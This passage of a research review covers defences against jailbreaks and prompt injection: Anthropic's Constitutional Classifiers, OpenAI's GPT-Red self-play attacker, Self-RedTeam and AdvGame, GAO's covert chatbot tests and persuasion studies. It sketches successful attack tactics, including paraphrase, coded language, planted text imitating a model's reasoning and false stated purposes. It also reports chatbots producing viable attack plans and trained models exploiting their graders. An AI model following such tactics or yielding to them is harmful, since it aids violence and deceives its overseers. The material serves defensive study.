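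Zhu and colleagues also altered harmless comments until a classifier flagged them, then tested four existing filters on both kinds of text. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails missed 9% of the toxic texts based on Wikipedia comments but flagged 60% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard missed 77% and flagged 3%.

To test how useful the examples were as training data, Zhu and colleagues retrained two classifiers, DistilBERT and Detoxify, on different versions of the set and evaluated them with the same two measures.

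| Examples added to training | DistilBERT: toxic missed | DistilBERT: harmless flagged | Detoxify: toxic missed | Detoxify: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 56% | 54% | 2% |
| Toxic, unfiltered | 17% | 76% | 23% | 24% |
| Toxic, filtered | 15% | 75% | 23% | 23% |
| Toxic and harmless, filtered | 13% | 66% | 23% | 21% |
| The same, with harmless examples repeated | 16% | 53% | 23% | 4% |

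Filtering the data made little difference. It raised the toxic share by only about six percentage points and may also have removed many of the most useful examples. Harmless examples made much more difference, as they had in WildJailbreak, once there were enough to balance the toxic ones. The test texts came from the same 25 attacks as the training texts, so these results provide little evidence about new kinds of attack.

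### Filters trained from written rules

These classifiers learned from existing comments that people had labelled. Anthropic wanted filters for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but few real examples exist, so it generated the training text from written rules. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had first tried training the chat model to resist successful attacks, but the improvement did not reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to code. They then built separate filters.

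1. People write a constitution, a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for instance, and explaining how to acquire restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model without safety training writes prompts for every category, then harmless and harmful responses to them. Another model removes any refusals.
3. Programs multiply this text by translating it, paraphrasing it, putting it into the form of known jailbreaks, and combining these changes.
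4. A language model that has descriptions of known jailbreaks writes further attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several messages.
5. The developers train one filter on prompts and another on responses, adding harmless text from contractors to limit false alarms.

If a new danger appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new data. The rewording in the third step exposes the filters to many versions of each request, and the filters generally became more robust with more kinds of change. Each reworded text keeps the label of its original, so the method relies on the changes preserving the meaning.

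The output filter has to work while the chat model is still writing, since users see the response as it appears. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates whether the complete response will be harmful, and it stops the response if the estimate passes a threshold. A stop is final, so what counts in use is the highest score so far, but training on that alone can be unstable because only one token at a time affects the result. Sharma and colleagues therefore use a mixture:

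score = (1 − ω) × (current score) + ω × (highest score so far)

ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

In an automated test, an improved version of these filters, trained on rules about chemical weapons, guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against thousands of generated jailbreaks, including types absent from the training data. The filters reduced attack success from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. The filters increased the computation required by 23.7%. All the jailbreaks in the test were versions of the same ten requests, and nobody adapted them to the filters.

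### Human attackers

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an earlier prototype, meaning one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of their 113 reports contained a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict for real use.

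The two main methods in the most successful reports were harmless-looking paraphrase and very long answers. In the first, the attacker reworded a forbidden question until it seemed innocent and asked for a long technical answer. In the pancake example, this would mean asking at length about cooking thin batters. The second method worked because an automated grader gave an answer a point for each expected detail it contained, so a long answer on a neighbouring subject could collect quite a few. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these attackers had mostly beaten the grader rather than the filters.

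A further test supports this. Sharma and colleagues sent a random tenth of the attackers' prompts to several versions of the system.

| System | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | 16% |
| Model with safety training | 14% |
| With safety training and an input filter | 2% |
| With safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

Even a model trained to refuse nothing gave a sufficiently harmful answer to only 16% of the prompts. Sharma and colleagues think the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters. If so, the filters led attackers to ask for something less useful. That is a benefit, but a different one from recognizing a disguised harmful request.

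The programmer Simon Willison objected on his blog to the focus on universal jailbreaks, because a method that works on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic reasons that a novice building a weapon needs reliable answers at many steps. The best attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If each step of a ten-step process had an independent 60% chance of a full answer, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But the steps are unlikely to be independent, since a trick that works on one question often works on similar ones, and the argument doesn't apply to harm that takes only one answer.

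In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a version of the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. The filters held for five days, but by the end four participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic counted 339 participants who passed at least one level, and estimates that they spent 3,700 hours on the challenge. Successful methods included coded text, role play and replacing telltale words with harmless ones. The conditions favoured the attackers because an automated grader showed them whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic didn't update the filters during the week.

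### Reading the prompt and the response together

Further testing showed that much of the vulnerability came from using two filters that each saw only half of the exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses. An attacker can scatter the pieces of a request through a long, harmless text and have the model put them together, so the input filter finds nothing to block. An attacker can also set up a private code in the prompt. If "snow" means flour and "the moon" means the frying pan, a response about snow falling on the moon could be a pancake recipe, but an output filter that never sees the prompt can't detect this.

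These disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of graduate-level science questions correctly in plain text, but only 32% and 49% under two such attacks. The difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model even less.

The first fix was a filter that checks each part of the response together with the prompt. The existing input filter did this well without special training, but the added check increased the computation used for filtering by 50%.

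The second repair was to use two stages. A small filter that needs little computing power checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger filter, which makes the decision. A false alarm in the first stage then uses some computing time instead of causing a refusal, so the first filter can be oversensitive.

The final version replaces the small filter with a linear probe, a formula that computes a weighted sum of the chat model's internal activations. The chat model has to compute these numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. Training it is awkward because the label applies to the whole exchange, and many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for an opening that occurs equally often in harmful and harmless exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens to get z, and weight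 the error at each position t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / (sum of exp(z) over all positions)

Positions that the probe rates as harmless get almost no weight, so it isn't penalized for rating a harmless opening that way. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange rightly gets a large weight, because one alarm is enough to cut off the response.

When the probe raises an alarm, a larger filter reads the exchange, and the system gives the two scores almost equal weight. This pair did better than two ordinary filters of different sizes because the probe's scores were less closely correlated with the larger filter's, so one could often catch what the other missed. This is possibly because the chat model must interpret a disguised request to answer it, and the probe has access to the result. On its own, however, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

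Paid attackers tested all four systems. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Filters' computing cost | High-risk attacks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
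| One filter for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost certainly fell, but the ranking by robustness is based on very few high-risk attacks. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four, so finding only one could be luck. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. This is good evidence that reading the whole exchange helps, but there is little evidence about which of the three is best. The systems also guarded different chat models, and the questions and payments changed between tests.

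The paper compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 version's 0.38%. The improvement shown in the table is smaller, because the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of attempts. Nobody in the paid programme found one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did find some, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

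### Multiplying a single attack

If determined attackers eventually succeed, a developer can try to limit how long each successful attack keeps working. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a filter could learn to block a new kind of jailbreak from one example. They call the central step of their method proliferation.

1. The developer notices a successful jailbreak.
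2. A language model summarizes how it works, then writes a similar attack for a different harmful request. It makes 1,000 attempts for each kind of jailbreak.
3. The developer trains the input filter on these attacks together with ordinary harmless prompts.
4. The developer adjusts the filter's threshold so that it blocks about as many harmless prompts as before.

Peng and colleagues tested six kinds of jailbreak, including PAIR, on three chat models protected by Llama Guard 2. Training on one example of each kind reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. They also tested altered versions of each kind, such as a coded attack with a different code, to imitate an attacker who changes a method after it stops working. The success rate of these altered attacks fell by a factor of about 15.

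They compared this with four other ways of using the multiplied attacks. In one, a language model wrote search patterns to match the text of an attack. The patterns cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but lost much more of their effect on the altered versions. A pattern depends on particular strings of characters, so a small change of wording can defeat it.

Generating more attacks per example improved the results greatly, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly. This suggests that the filter mainly needed training on one trick applied to many different requests, so that it could separate the trick from the subject of the original example.

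Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. These prompts came from WildChat, which also supplied harmless training data, and most of them probably look nothing like a jailbreak. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the filter would block a harmless role-play or a harmless puzzle in code. WildJailbreak's harmless counterparts to jailbreaks are meant to prevent this kind of over-refusal.

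The altered attacks were also fixed in advance, so no attacker searched for a way past the retrained filter. And the method starts only after someone notices a successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can detect harmful responses by reviewing them after the chat model sends them. Detection would then come too late if a single response is enough to cause harm.

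## GPT-Red: an attacker and its targets trained together

A developer can keep training an attacker against targets that are learning to resist it, instead of waiting for somebody to notice a successful attack. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model trained in this way to attack other language models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that its training used roughly as much computing power as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks as training data for GPT-5.6. Most of the work is about prompt injection, and a much smaller part is about jailbreaks.

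### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A prompt injection is a planted instruction that hijacks a model. Many models now work as agents, which read web pages, emails and files and can send messages or buy things. Suppose a user asks an agent to find and save a pancake recipe, and one of the web pages contains an instruction to order a waffle iron. This is an indirect injection, because the instruction comes from a third party. In a direct injection, the user writes the instruction and tries to override the developer's rules, such as never revealing a PIN.

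Ordering a waffle iron is harmless. The agent's mistake would be following an instruction in a web page. It should ignore the planted sentence and finish saving the recipe. With a jailbreak, the model should instead refuse or give a safe partial answer. A model could easily be good at resisting one kind of attack and bad at the other.

### One training step

OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it by self-play, in which the attacker and its targets learn by competing. In the pancake example, one step would go as follows.

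1. **Draw a scenario and a target.** The program picks a task, here the request for a recipe, and one of several target models.
2. **Set a goal and limits.** The attacker has to make the target order a waffle iron, and it may change only one search result.
3. **Let the attacker practise.** It writes a message, sends it to the target, reads what the target did and revises the message. Only the final version counts.
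4. **Check the attack.** Programs and language models test whether the message keeps to the limits, such as the length and format of a real search result. An invalid attack earns no reward.
5. **Run the target** with the final message in place.
6. **Reward both sides.** The attacker earns a reward if the target orders the waffle iron. The target earns one for resisting the attack and saving the recipe.
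7. **Update both models** by reinforcement learning.

The two rewards are usually not exact opposites, because the attacker and the target can both fail. This happens if the target ignores the waffle iron but also abandons the recipe. The target therefore can't do well by refusing to work whenever a page looks suspicious. OpenAI built most of the scenarios from ordinary training tasks, so the target nearly always had a real task to finish.

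Training makes the attacker more efficient. Wallace and colleagues also tested an untrained attacker, which either revised one message over many queries or sent the same number of independent messages. Revision succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

The validity check matters because a trained attacker will exploit any mistake in the grading. Many of the direct injection scenarios have rules that a program can check, but even these rules can be ambiguous. In one scenario, the rules forbade symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the program counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often used ambiguities like this one.

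### Scoring a jailbreak

In the jailbreak scenarios, the attacker receives a forbidden request and tries to steer a conversation towards it, in one message or several. For example, it might turn a harmless conversation about debugging into a request for help with malware. Wallace and colleagues score the target's response with a rubric that measures how close it comes to the most harmful possible answer to the forbidden request. The attacker tries to raise this score while the target tries to lower it.

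The rubric is tied to the original goal, so an attacker gains little from semantic drift, a protection that ToxSearch lacks. For example, if the goal is a pancake recipe, an answer about the history of pancakes gets a low score.

A rubric can still give a high score to an attack that obtains nothing new. If a user supplied a pancake recipe and asked for a French translation, the response would contain a complete recipe and score highly, although the user already had the recipe. OpenAI therefore rejects any attack that already contains the forbidden content and asks only for a superficial change to it.

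OpenAI also rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user. This check should prevent the kind of gibberish that some earlier prompt generators produced. But a real attacker can send something implausible, such as a string of nonsense, and a target trained only on plausible conversations gets no practice at resisting it.

Partial scores are still a weak point because an attacker may be able to earn points with long answers on related subjects, as participants did in Anthropic's tests. An example jailbreak in Wallace and colleagues' paper shows how hard such cases are to judge. The attacker wants instructions for making a chemical weapon, but its message asks about laboratory work on an imaginary perfume. A reply might contain a technique useful for both, or nothing that would help with the weapon. Wallace and colleagues withheld the target's reply because they considered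 it harmful.

In the jailbreak scenarios, unlike the injection scenarios, the target has no separate task to finish, so it could get the lowest possible harm score by refusing everything. Training therefore has to reward it for helping in some other way. GPT-5.6 also trained on a wide range of ordinary tasks, which may have been enough, but Wallace and colleagues don't describe any harmless conversations that the attacker makes look harmful.

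### Fixed attackers, trained attackers and several targets

To find out whether training the attacker was worthwhile, Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could practise on the target, and an attacker trained by self-play. The target trained against the self-play attacker became the most robust, and its robustness rose fastest. They measured robustness on held-out direct injections and report curves for a single target, so the result is not direct evidence about jailbreaks.

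During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the target learned to resist its current method and recovered when the attacker found a new one. Plain commands to ignore earlier instructions appeared early, followed by more elaborate attacks. In one, the planted text imitates the target's private reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's instruction as a conclusion it has already reached. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a collection of these attacks, while GPT-5.6, which trained on attacks from GPT-Red, resisted 95.9%.

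Training two models together could also lead to cycles, in which the attacker forgets old attacks as the target forgets how to resist them. Wallace and colleagues checked for this by testing saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the target. Later attackers did better against nearly every version of the target. An attacker trained against a fixed target became good at beating that target but did worse against others, and was more prone to mode collapse.

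Self-play with only one target also often led to mode collapse, because the attacker needs only one method that beats the target. Adding targets with different strengths forced the attacker to learn each one's weaknesses. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks that had beaten one model on the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had learned to adapt its attacks to the target. This is indirect evidence that the attacks were varied, but a count of distinct attacks like the one by Kwon and colleagues would have shown more clearly how much the extra targets helped.

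### Testing GPT-5.6

OpenAI finished GPT-Red before using it to generate prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-5.6 was not one of the models trained alongside it. *GPT‑Red* (2026), the OpenAI announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that in a recreated version of a public contest, GPT-Red found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal because others could misuse it.

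To test GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each had succeeded against another model. They put the weaker half into GPT-5.6's training data and kept the stronger half for testing. This is a harder test than a random split, which would have made the two halves equally strong. They also held out one dataset from each broad type of task, and everything involving programming agents. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks, depending on the held-out set, though some of the failures may be grading errors.

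GPT-Red also made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the recreated contest, and fewer than 4% succeeded. The held-out sets, where failure rates were higher, include attacks chosen for their strength, whereas the 4% is an average over all attempts. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the original contest, except one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success.

A new search, like the one Samvelyan and colleagues ran on their retrained model, is a better test than held-out prompts. But GPT-Red had trained only on models up to GPT-5.5, so although it could revise its messages after seeing GPT-5.6's responses, it had not learned from thousands of earlier attempts on that model. Training it further against GPT-5.6 and then repeating the search would be a harder test.

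The 4% is also a rate per attempt, which makes it look lower than the attack success rates in most other studies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per attempt with the next major model, GPT-6 Astra. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker who made twenty would have a 54% chance of at least one success at the older rate and a 4% chance at the newer one.

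### How much of this concerns harmful text

Very little of this evidence concerns harmful text. Wallace and colleagues describe adding prompt injections to GPT-5.6's training, but no other kind of attack. They acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, and they report no jailbreak results for GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes tests of harmful text. The table below gives the percentage of difficult cases that each model handled acceptably. The first row covers instructions planted in search results and function calls. The other rows measure how often responses in challenging user conversations stayed within OpenAI's content rules.

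| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections in search and function calls | 69.7% | – | 91.0% |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 97.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Hate and harassment | 94.3% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Extremism | 100% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| Sexual content | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| Gore | 83.1% | 80.0% | 70.8% |

Resistance to injections rose by 21 percentage points, while the results for harmful text hardly changed, except for gore, where they got worse. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on a separate test of jailbreaks that adapt over several messages. OpenAI calls that test a rough guide because its design is still changing. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT followed in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers that version, again reports jailbreak resistance comparable to earlier models. Acceptable responses on sexual content fell to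 91.4%, from 97.0% for the model that version replaced.

R2D2's training also failed to carry over to questions in the past tense. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.5 in many ways besides its training on injections, so the comparison can't prove that such training has no effect on jailbreaks. Any benefit was too small to appear in these tests.

There is little evidence on over-refusal. Wallace and colleagues say they measured it but give no figures. OpenAI reports in its announcement that targeted tests found no loss of normal capabilities and suggests that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests, but it gives no figures either. The suggestion is plausible because the target in the injection scenarios had to finish its task to earn its reward.

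GPT-6 Astra is the first of these models with evidence of a large gain against jailbreaks. OpenAI tested it on a fixed set of prompts about biological weapons, violence and hacking, written by GPT-Red and other attacker models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, which suggests that other attackers had supplied some. Astra refused most of the prompts. It also did better than earlier models against held-out attackers that adapt over several messages. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

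That gap probably exaggerates the improvement if those tests used the same kind of prompts. The attackers wrote the fixed set to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on it. Half the set came from a held-out attacker, which removes the advantage of familiar training data, but those prompts were also written to jailbreak the earlier models. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques but doesn't separate out how much came from attacker-written prompts.

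Astra also refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors while responding more safely to harmful ones, so its gains are unlikely to come from refusing indiscriminately. None of its jailbreak tests covered abusive or hateful text. The effect of training on GPT-Red's attacks has not been measured for the toxic output that ToxSearch and the earlier prompt generators looked for.

### Self-play on refusals

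Two smaller projects applied self-play directly to harmful requests and published their numbers. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* introduces Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and target. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdvGame, which uses two separate models. In both methods, the attacker rewords plain requests from WildJailbreak. Half of the requests used in Self-RedTeam are harmful and half are harmless.

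The attacker can also win with the harmless requests. It can reword "How do I clean a pancake pan?" until it sounds like a request for a recipe, and it earns a reward if the target refuses. A target that refuses everything would lose all of these rounds, so training penalizes over-refusal. GPT-Red's jailbreak scenarios don't obviously include such a penalty.

If Self-RedTeam's training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the attacker nor the target can do better by changing its behaviour alone, then provably no prompt draws an unsafe response. The proof assumes that a judge gives unsafe responses a negative score and plain refusals a score of zero. If some prompt drew an unsafe response, the attacker would do better by switching to that prompt, and the target would then do better by refusing it, so training would not yet be at an equilibrium. The guarantee covers only responses the judge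 scores as unsafe, and real training may never reach an equilibrium. The actual rewards also include terms that the proof leaves out.

Paulus and colleagues object to zero-sum training, which Self-RedTeam uses, because the attacker could win by confusing the target into writing gibberish. Gibberish is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker wins on a harmful request only if the target complies, and on a harmless one only if the target declines. They also argue against using one model for both roles, because a model that can write harmful attacks on request is already unsafe as a target.

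The projects also handle semantic drift differently. Self-RedTeam's attacker earns a bonus if its rewording is in the same class as the seed (harmful or harmless), so a request about one crime could become a request about another and still earn the bonus. AdvGame's judge checks whether the rewording preserves the seed's meaning. A rewording that fails this check can never beat one that passes, and the target isn't trained on its responses to it.

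Paulus and colleagues tested both methods on two chat models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first four rows show the share of attacks that succeeded. PAIR generated new attacks against each trained model.

| Test | Qwen: original | Qwen: Self-RedTeam | Qwen: AdvGame | Llama: original | Llama: Self-RedTeam | Llama: AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, ready-made jailbreaks | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
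| WildJailbreak, rewritten harmful | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Do Anything Now | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| PAIR, new attacks | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| WildJailbreak, rewritten harmless: answered | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |

AdvGame worked very well on Qwen, where new attacks by PAIR succeeded about a sixth as often as before and the model still answered 94% of the disguised harmless requests. It worked less well on Llama, where the trained model refused 30% of the harmless requests and the Do Anything Now templates still worked 42% of the time.

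The comparison with Self-RedTeam on Llama may be unfair. Paulus and colleagues used the published Self-RedTeam version of Qwen but had to train the Llama version themselves. Their Llama model answered 72.8% of the disguised harmless requests, whereas Self-RedTeam's developers report 93.6% for theirs. That figure depends on the training setup, and it fell to 52.8% when the developers removed the private reasoning that the model writes before each message.

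AdvGame's attacker wrote only readable prompts, and the training protected models less well against attacks that append nonsensical strings. These attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time on both AdvGame models, which resisted them no better than Qwen trained with Self-RedTeam. GPT-Red's plausibility check might leave a similar weakness.

Both projects also tested whether the attacker needs to learn, this time using harmful requests rather than injections. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* compared self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Rewritten WildJailbreak requests succeeded 27% of the time after self-play and 51% after training on fixed attacks. Both methods cut the model's win rate on a test of ordinary instructions from 37% to between 21% and 23%. Adding ordinary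 conversations to the training restored the win rate but narrowed the gap in attack success, to 37% after self-play and 51% after training on fixed attacks.

In AdvGame, training the attacker reduced attack success on the rewritten requests from 16.6% to 8.5%, but made almost no difference on HarmBench (5.1% against 4.7%). The judging method mattered more. In the full method, the judge compares two responses and picks the better one. When it scored each response separately instead, attack success rose to 30.8% on the rewritten requests and 14.1% on HarmBench. Paulus and colleagues suggest that separate scores are easier for the models to exploit. Joint training evidently doesn't solve the problem of unreliable judges, since the attacker and the target both adapt to whatever the judge rewards.

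Self-play kept the attacks more varied. In the Self-RedTeam experiments, an attacker trained against a fixed target used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks, according to GPT-4o's labels. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. But all of these attacks were single messages, and the trained models remained vulnerable to longer conversations. X-Teaming succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 88% of the time before self-play and 80% after.

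## Misuse, covert tests and the release of attack data

Most of the attacks described so far were experiments by researchers or developers. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tried to misuse four commercial chatbots by hand, without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released that November, reports that all four gave information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

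### The covert tests

Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO how people could use commercial AI to cause harm. After talking to experts, the investigators chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. They randomly assigned two of the four most-used platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to each scenario and identified them only by letter in the results.

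*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the investigators tested four platforms while posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prewritten prompts from academic studies, a US standards agency and the research organization MITRE, but these failed on all four. They then improvised, basing each new message on the platform's last answer. Each test was to end when the platform produced information that looked feasible, or after 24 working hours without it. All the tests took less than 12 hours.

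According to GAO, each platform refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got around this with "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". GAO has not published the wording they used. Anthropic's reply, quoted in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), gives a general idea of one such technique. The company does not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. The pancake attacker does this by claiming to be preparing for a food safety inspection. Under Davis and colleagues' rule, the claimed purpose doesn't change the request.

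To judge the answers, the investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an official at an association of electric companies, looked for the suggested materials in shops, and visited the suggested locations. Kevin Walsh of GAO said in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) that the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect. The investigators built nothing, and Brinsa notes that they could not verify every step. They called information viable if a person could probably carry out a plan based on it, whether or not the attack would succeed. The site visits also revealed mistakes in the answers, including roads in the wrong place.

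The experts judged whether the content would work, which is a much better check than a toxicity score or a search for refusal phrases.

### What four tests can show

GAO tested each platform once and succeeded all four times. This rules out a very low success rate for such attacks but doesn't give a reliable estimate of the rate. A team with a 50% chance of success on each platform would still succeed on all four about 6% of the time. The results also can't be used to rank the companies, since their names are hidden and each platform was tested with only one scenario.

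The tests provide little evidence about paraphrase in particular, because the investigators combined new wording with false purposes and long conversations. Without the prompts, outsiders cannot tell which of these mattered. Anthropic told GAO that it could not verify the findings. All four companies said they had improved their products since the spring, and GAO has not reported repeating the tests on the newer versions.

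The test also had no comparison team working without AI. GAO acknowledges the information wasn't new, but says the chatbots combined it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. A second team with a search engine and the same deadline would have shown how much time the chatbots saved.

The companies' own counts make the platforms look much safer. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. If each response independently had that chance of failing, 325 responses would include at least one failure 95% of the time. Real conversations are worse in one respect, because an attacker can use each answer to choose the next question. Several acceptable answers can also add up to a plan, which a review of single responses would miss.

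Walsh described a similar discussion with one company about more than 300 prompts. The company classed about a third of the outcomes as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that the investigators had still got what they wanted.

### Ordinary persuasion

GAO's investigators did not need a search program, and experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School suggest that an attacker may not need much practice either. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini with persuasion techniques that work on people. To use authority, a user who wants the forbidden pancake recipe might say that a famous chef had recommended the chatbot for this. To use commitment, the user first asks for something similar but permitted, such as a waffle recipe, and then for the pancakes.

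GeekWire reports that the experiment covered 28,000 conversations in which the model was asked either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. It complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of those that used a persuasion technique.

In 2026, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues ran a larger version of their study on three newer models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* reports that, over 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance with requests about making regulated drugs from 35.3% to 51.3%. The gain was smaller than in the first study, but this doesn't prove that reasoning made the models more resistant, because the first study's averages also include requests for insults.

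This is better evidence than most jailbreak studies offer, because the control conversations show how often the models comply without persuasion. They did so more than a third of the time, so the models did not reliably refuse these requests. If every plain request had an independent 35.3% chance of an answer, asking twice would succeed 58% of the time (1 − 0.647²), more often than asking once with persuasion. In practice the chance surely differs between models and requests, so repetition would help less, but persuasion at this strength still helps an attacker about as much as a second try.

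A model can also comply without giving useful help, for example by agreeing and then describing a reaction that doesn't work. The Wharton experiments establish that simple social pressure can affect whether a model answers. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, which used a stricter judge, persuasion also beat repeated rephrasing. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* quotes Meincke as saying that people can bypass protections with "basic persuasion techniques". His data support that claim as it applies to whether a model answers.

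### Demonstrations and incidents

GAO's tests and the Wharton experiments were demonstrations, and nobody meant to use the answers. The same is true of a late 2025 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, in which simulated users planned shootings, assassinations and bombings. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in roughly 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Results varied widely by product, with Perplexity assisting every time and Claude discouraging violence in 76% of its responses. An attacker using some of these products may not need clever rewording.

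AI companies are the main public sources on misuse incidents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud and work on weapons. Anthropic describes the cases as the most notable and novel it found and says they aren't typical, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is. Companies can also report only the misuse they detect.

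Serious cases include an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target US naval forces, described in *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026). *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) reports attempts to develop biological weapons and a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign against Ukraine. In another of Anthropic's cases, users in Houthi-controlled Yemen tried to develop advanced missiles. Their test of a guided rocket failed, and they never fielded a working device, according to AP (2026). Outside Anthropic's cases, *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) mentions mass shootings in Florida and Canada that, according to the authorities, the gunmen had used AI to plan.

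A case of misuse is evidence about paraphrase attacks only if the model would have refused the plain request. Much of what a rocket engineer or a propagandist needs is ordinary programming, translation or physics, which a chatbot will provide without disguise. A better example is from November 2025, when Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude in a hacking campaign against about thirty organizations and got into a few of them. The hackers told the model that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own.

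### How much help a jailbreak gives

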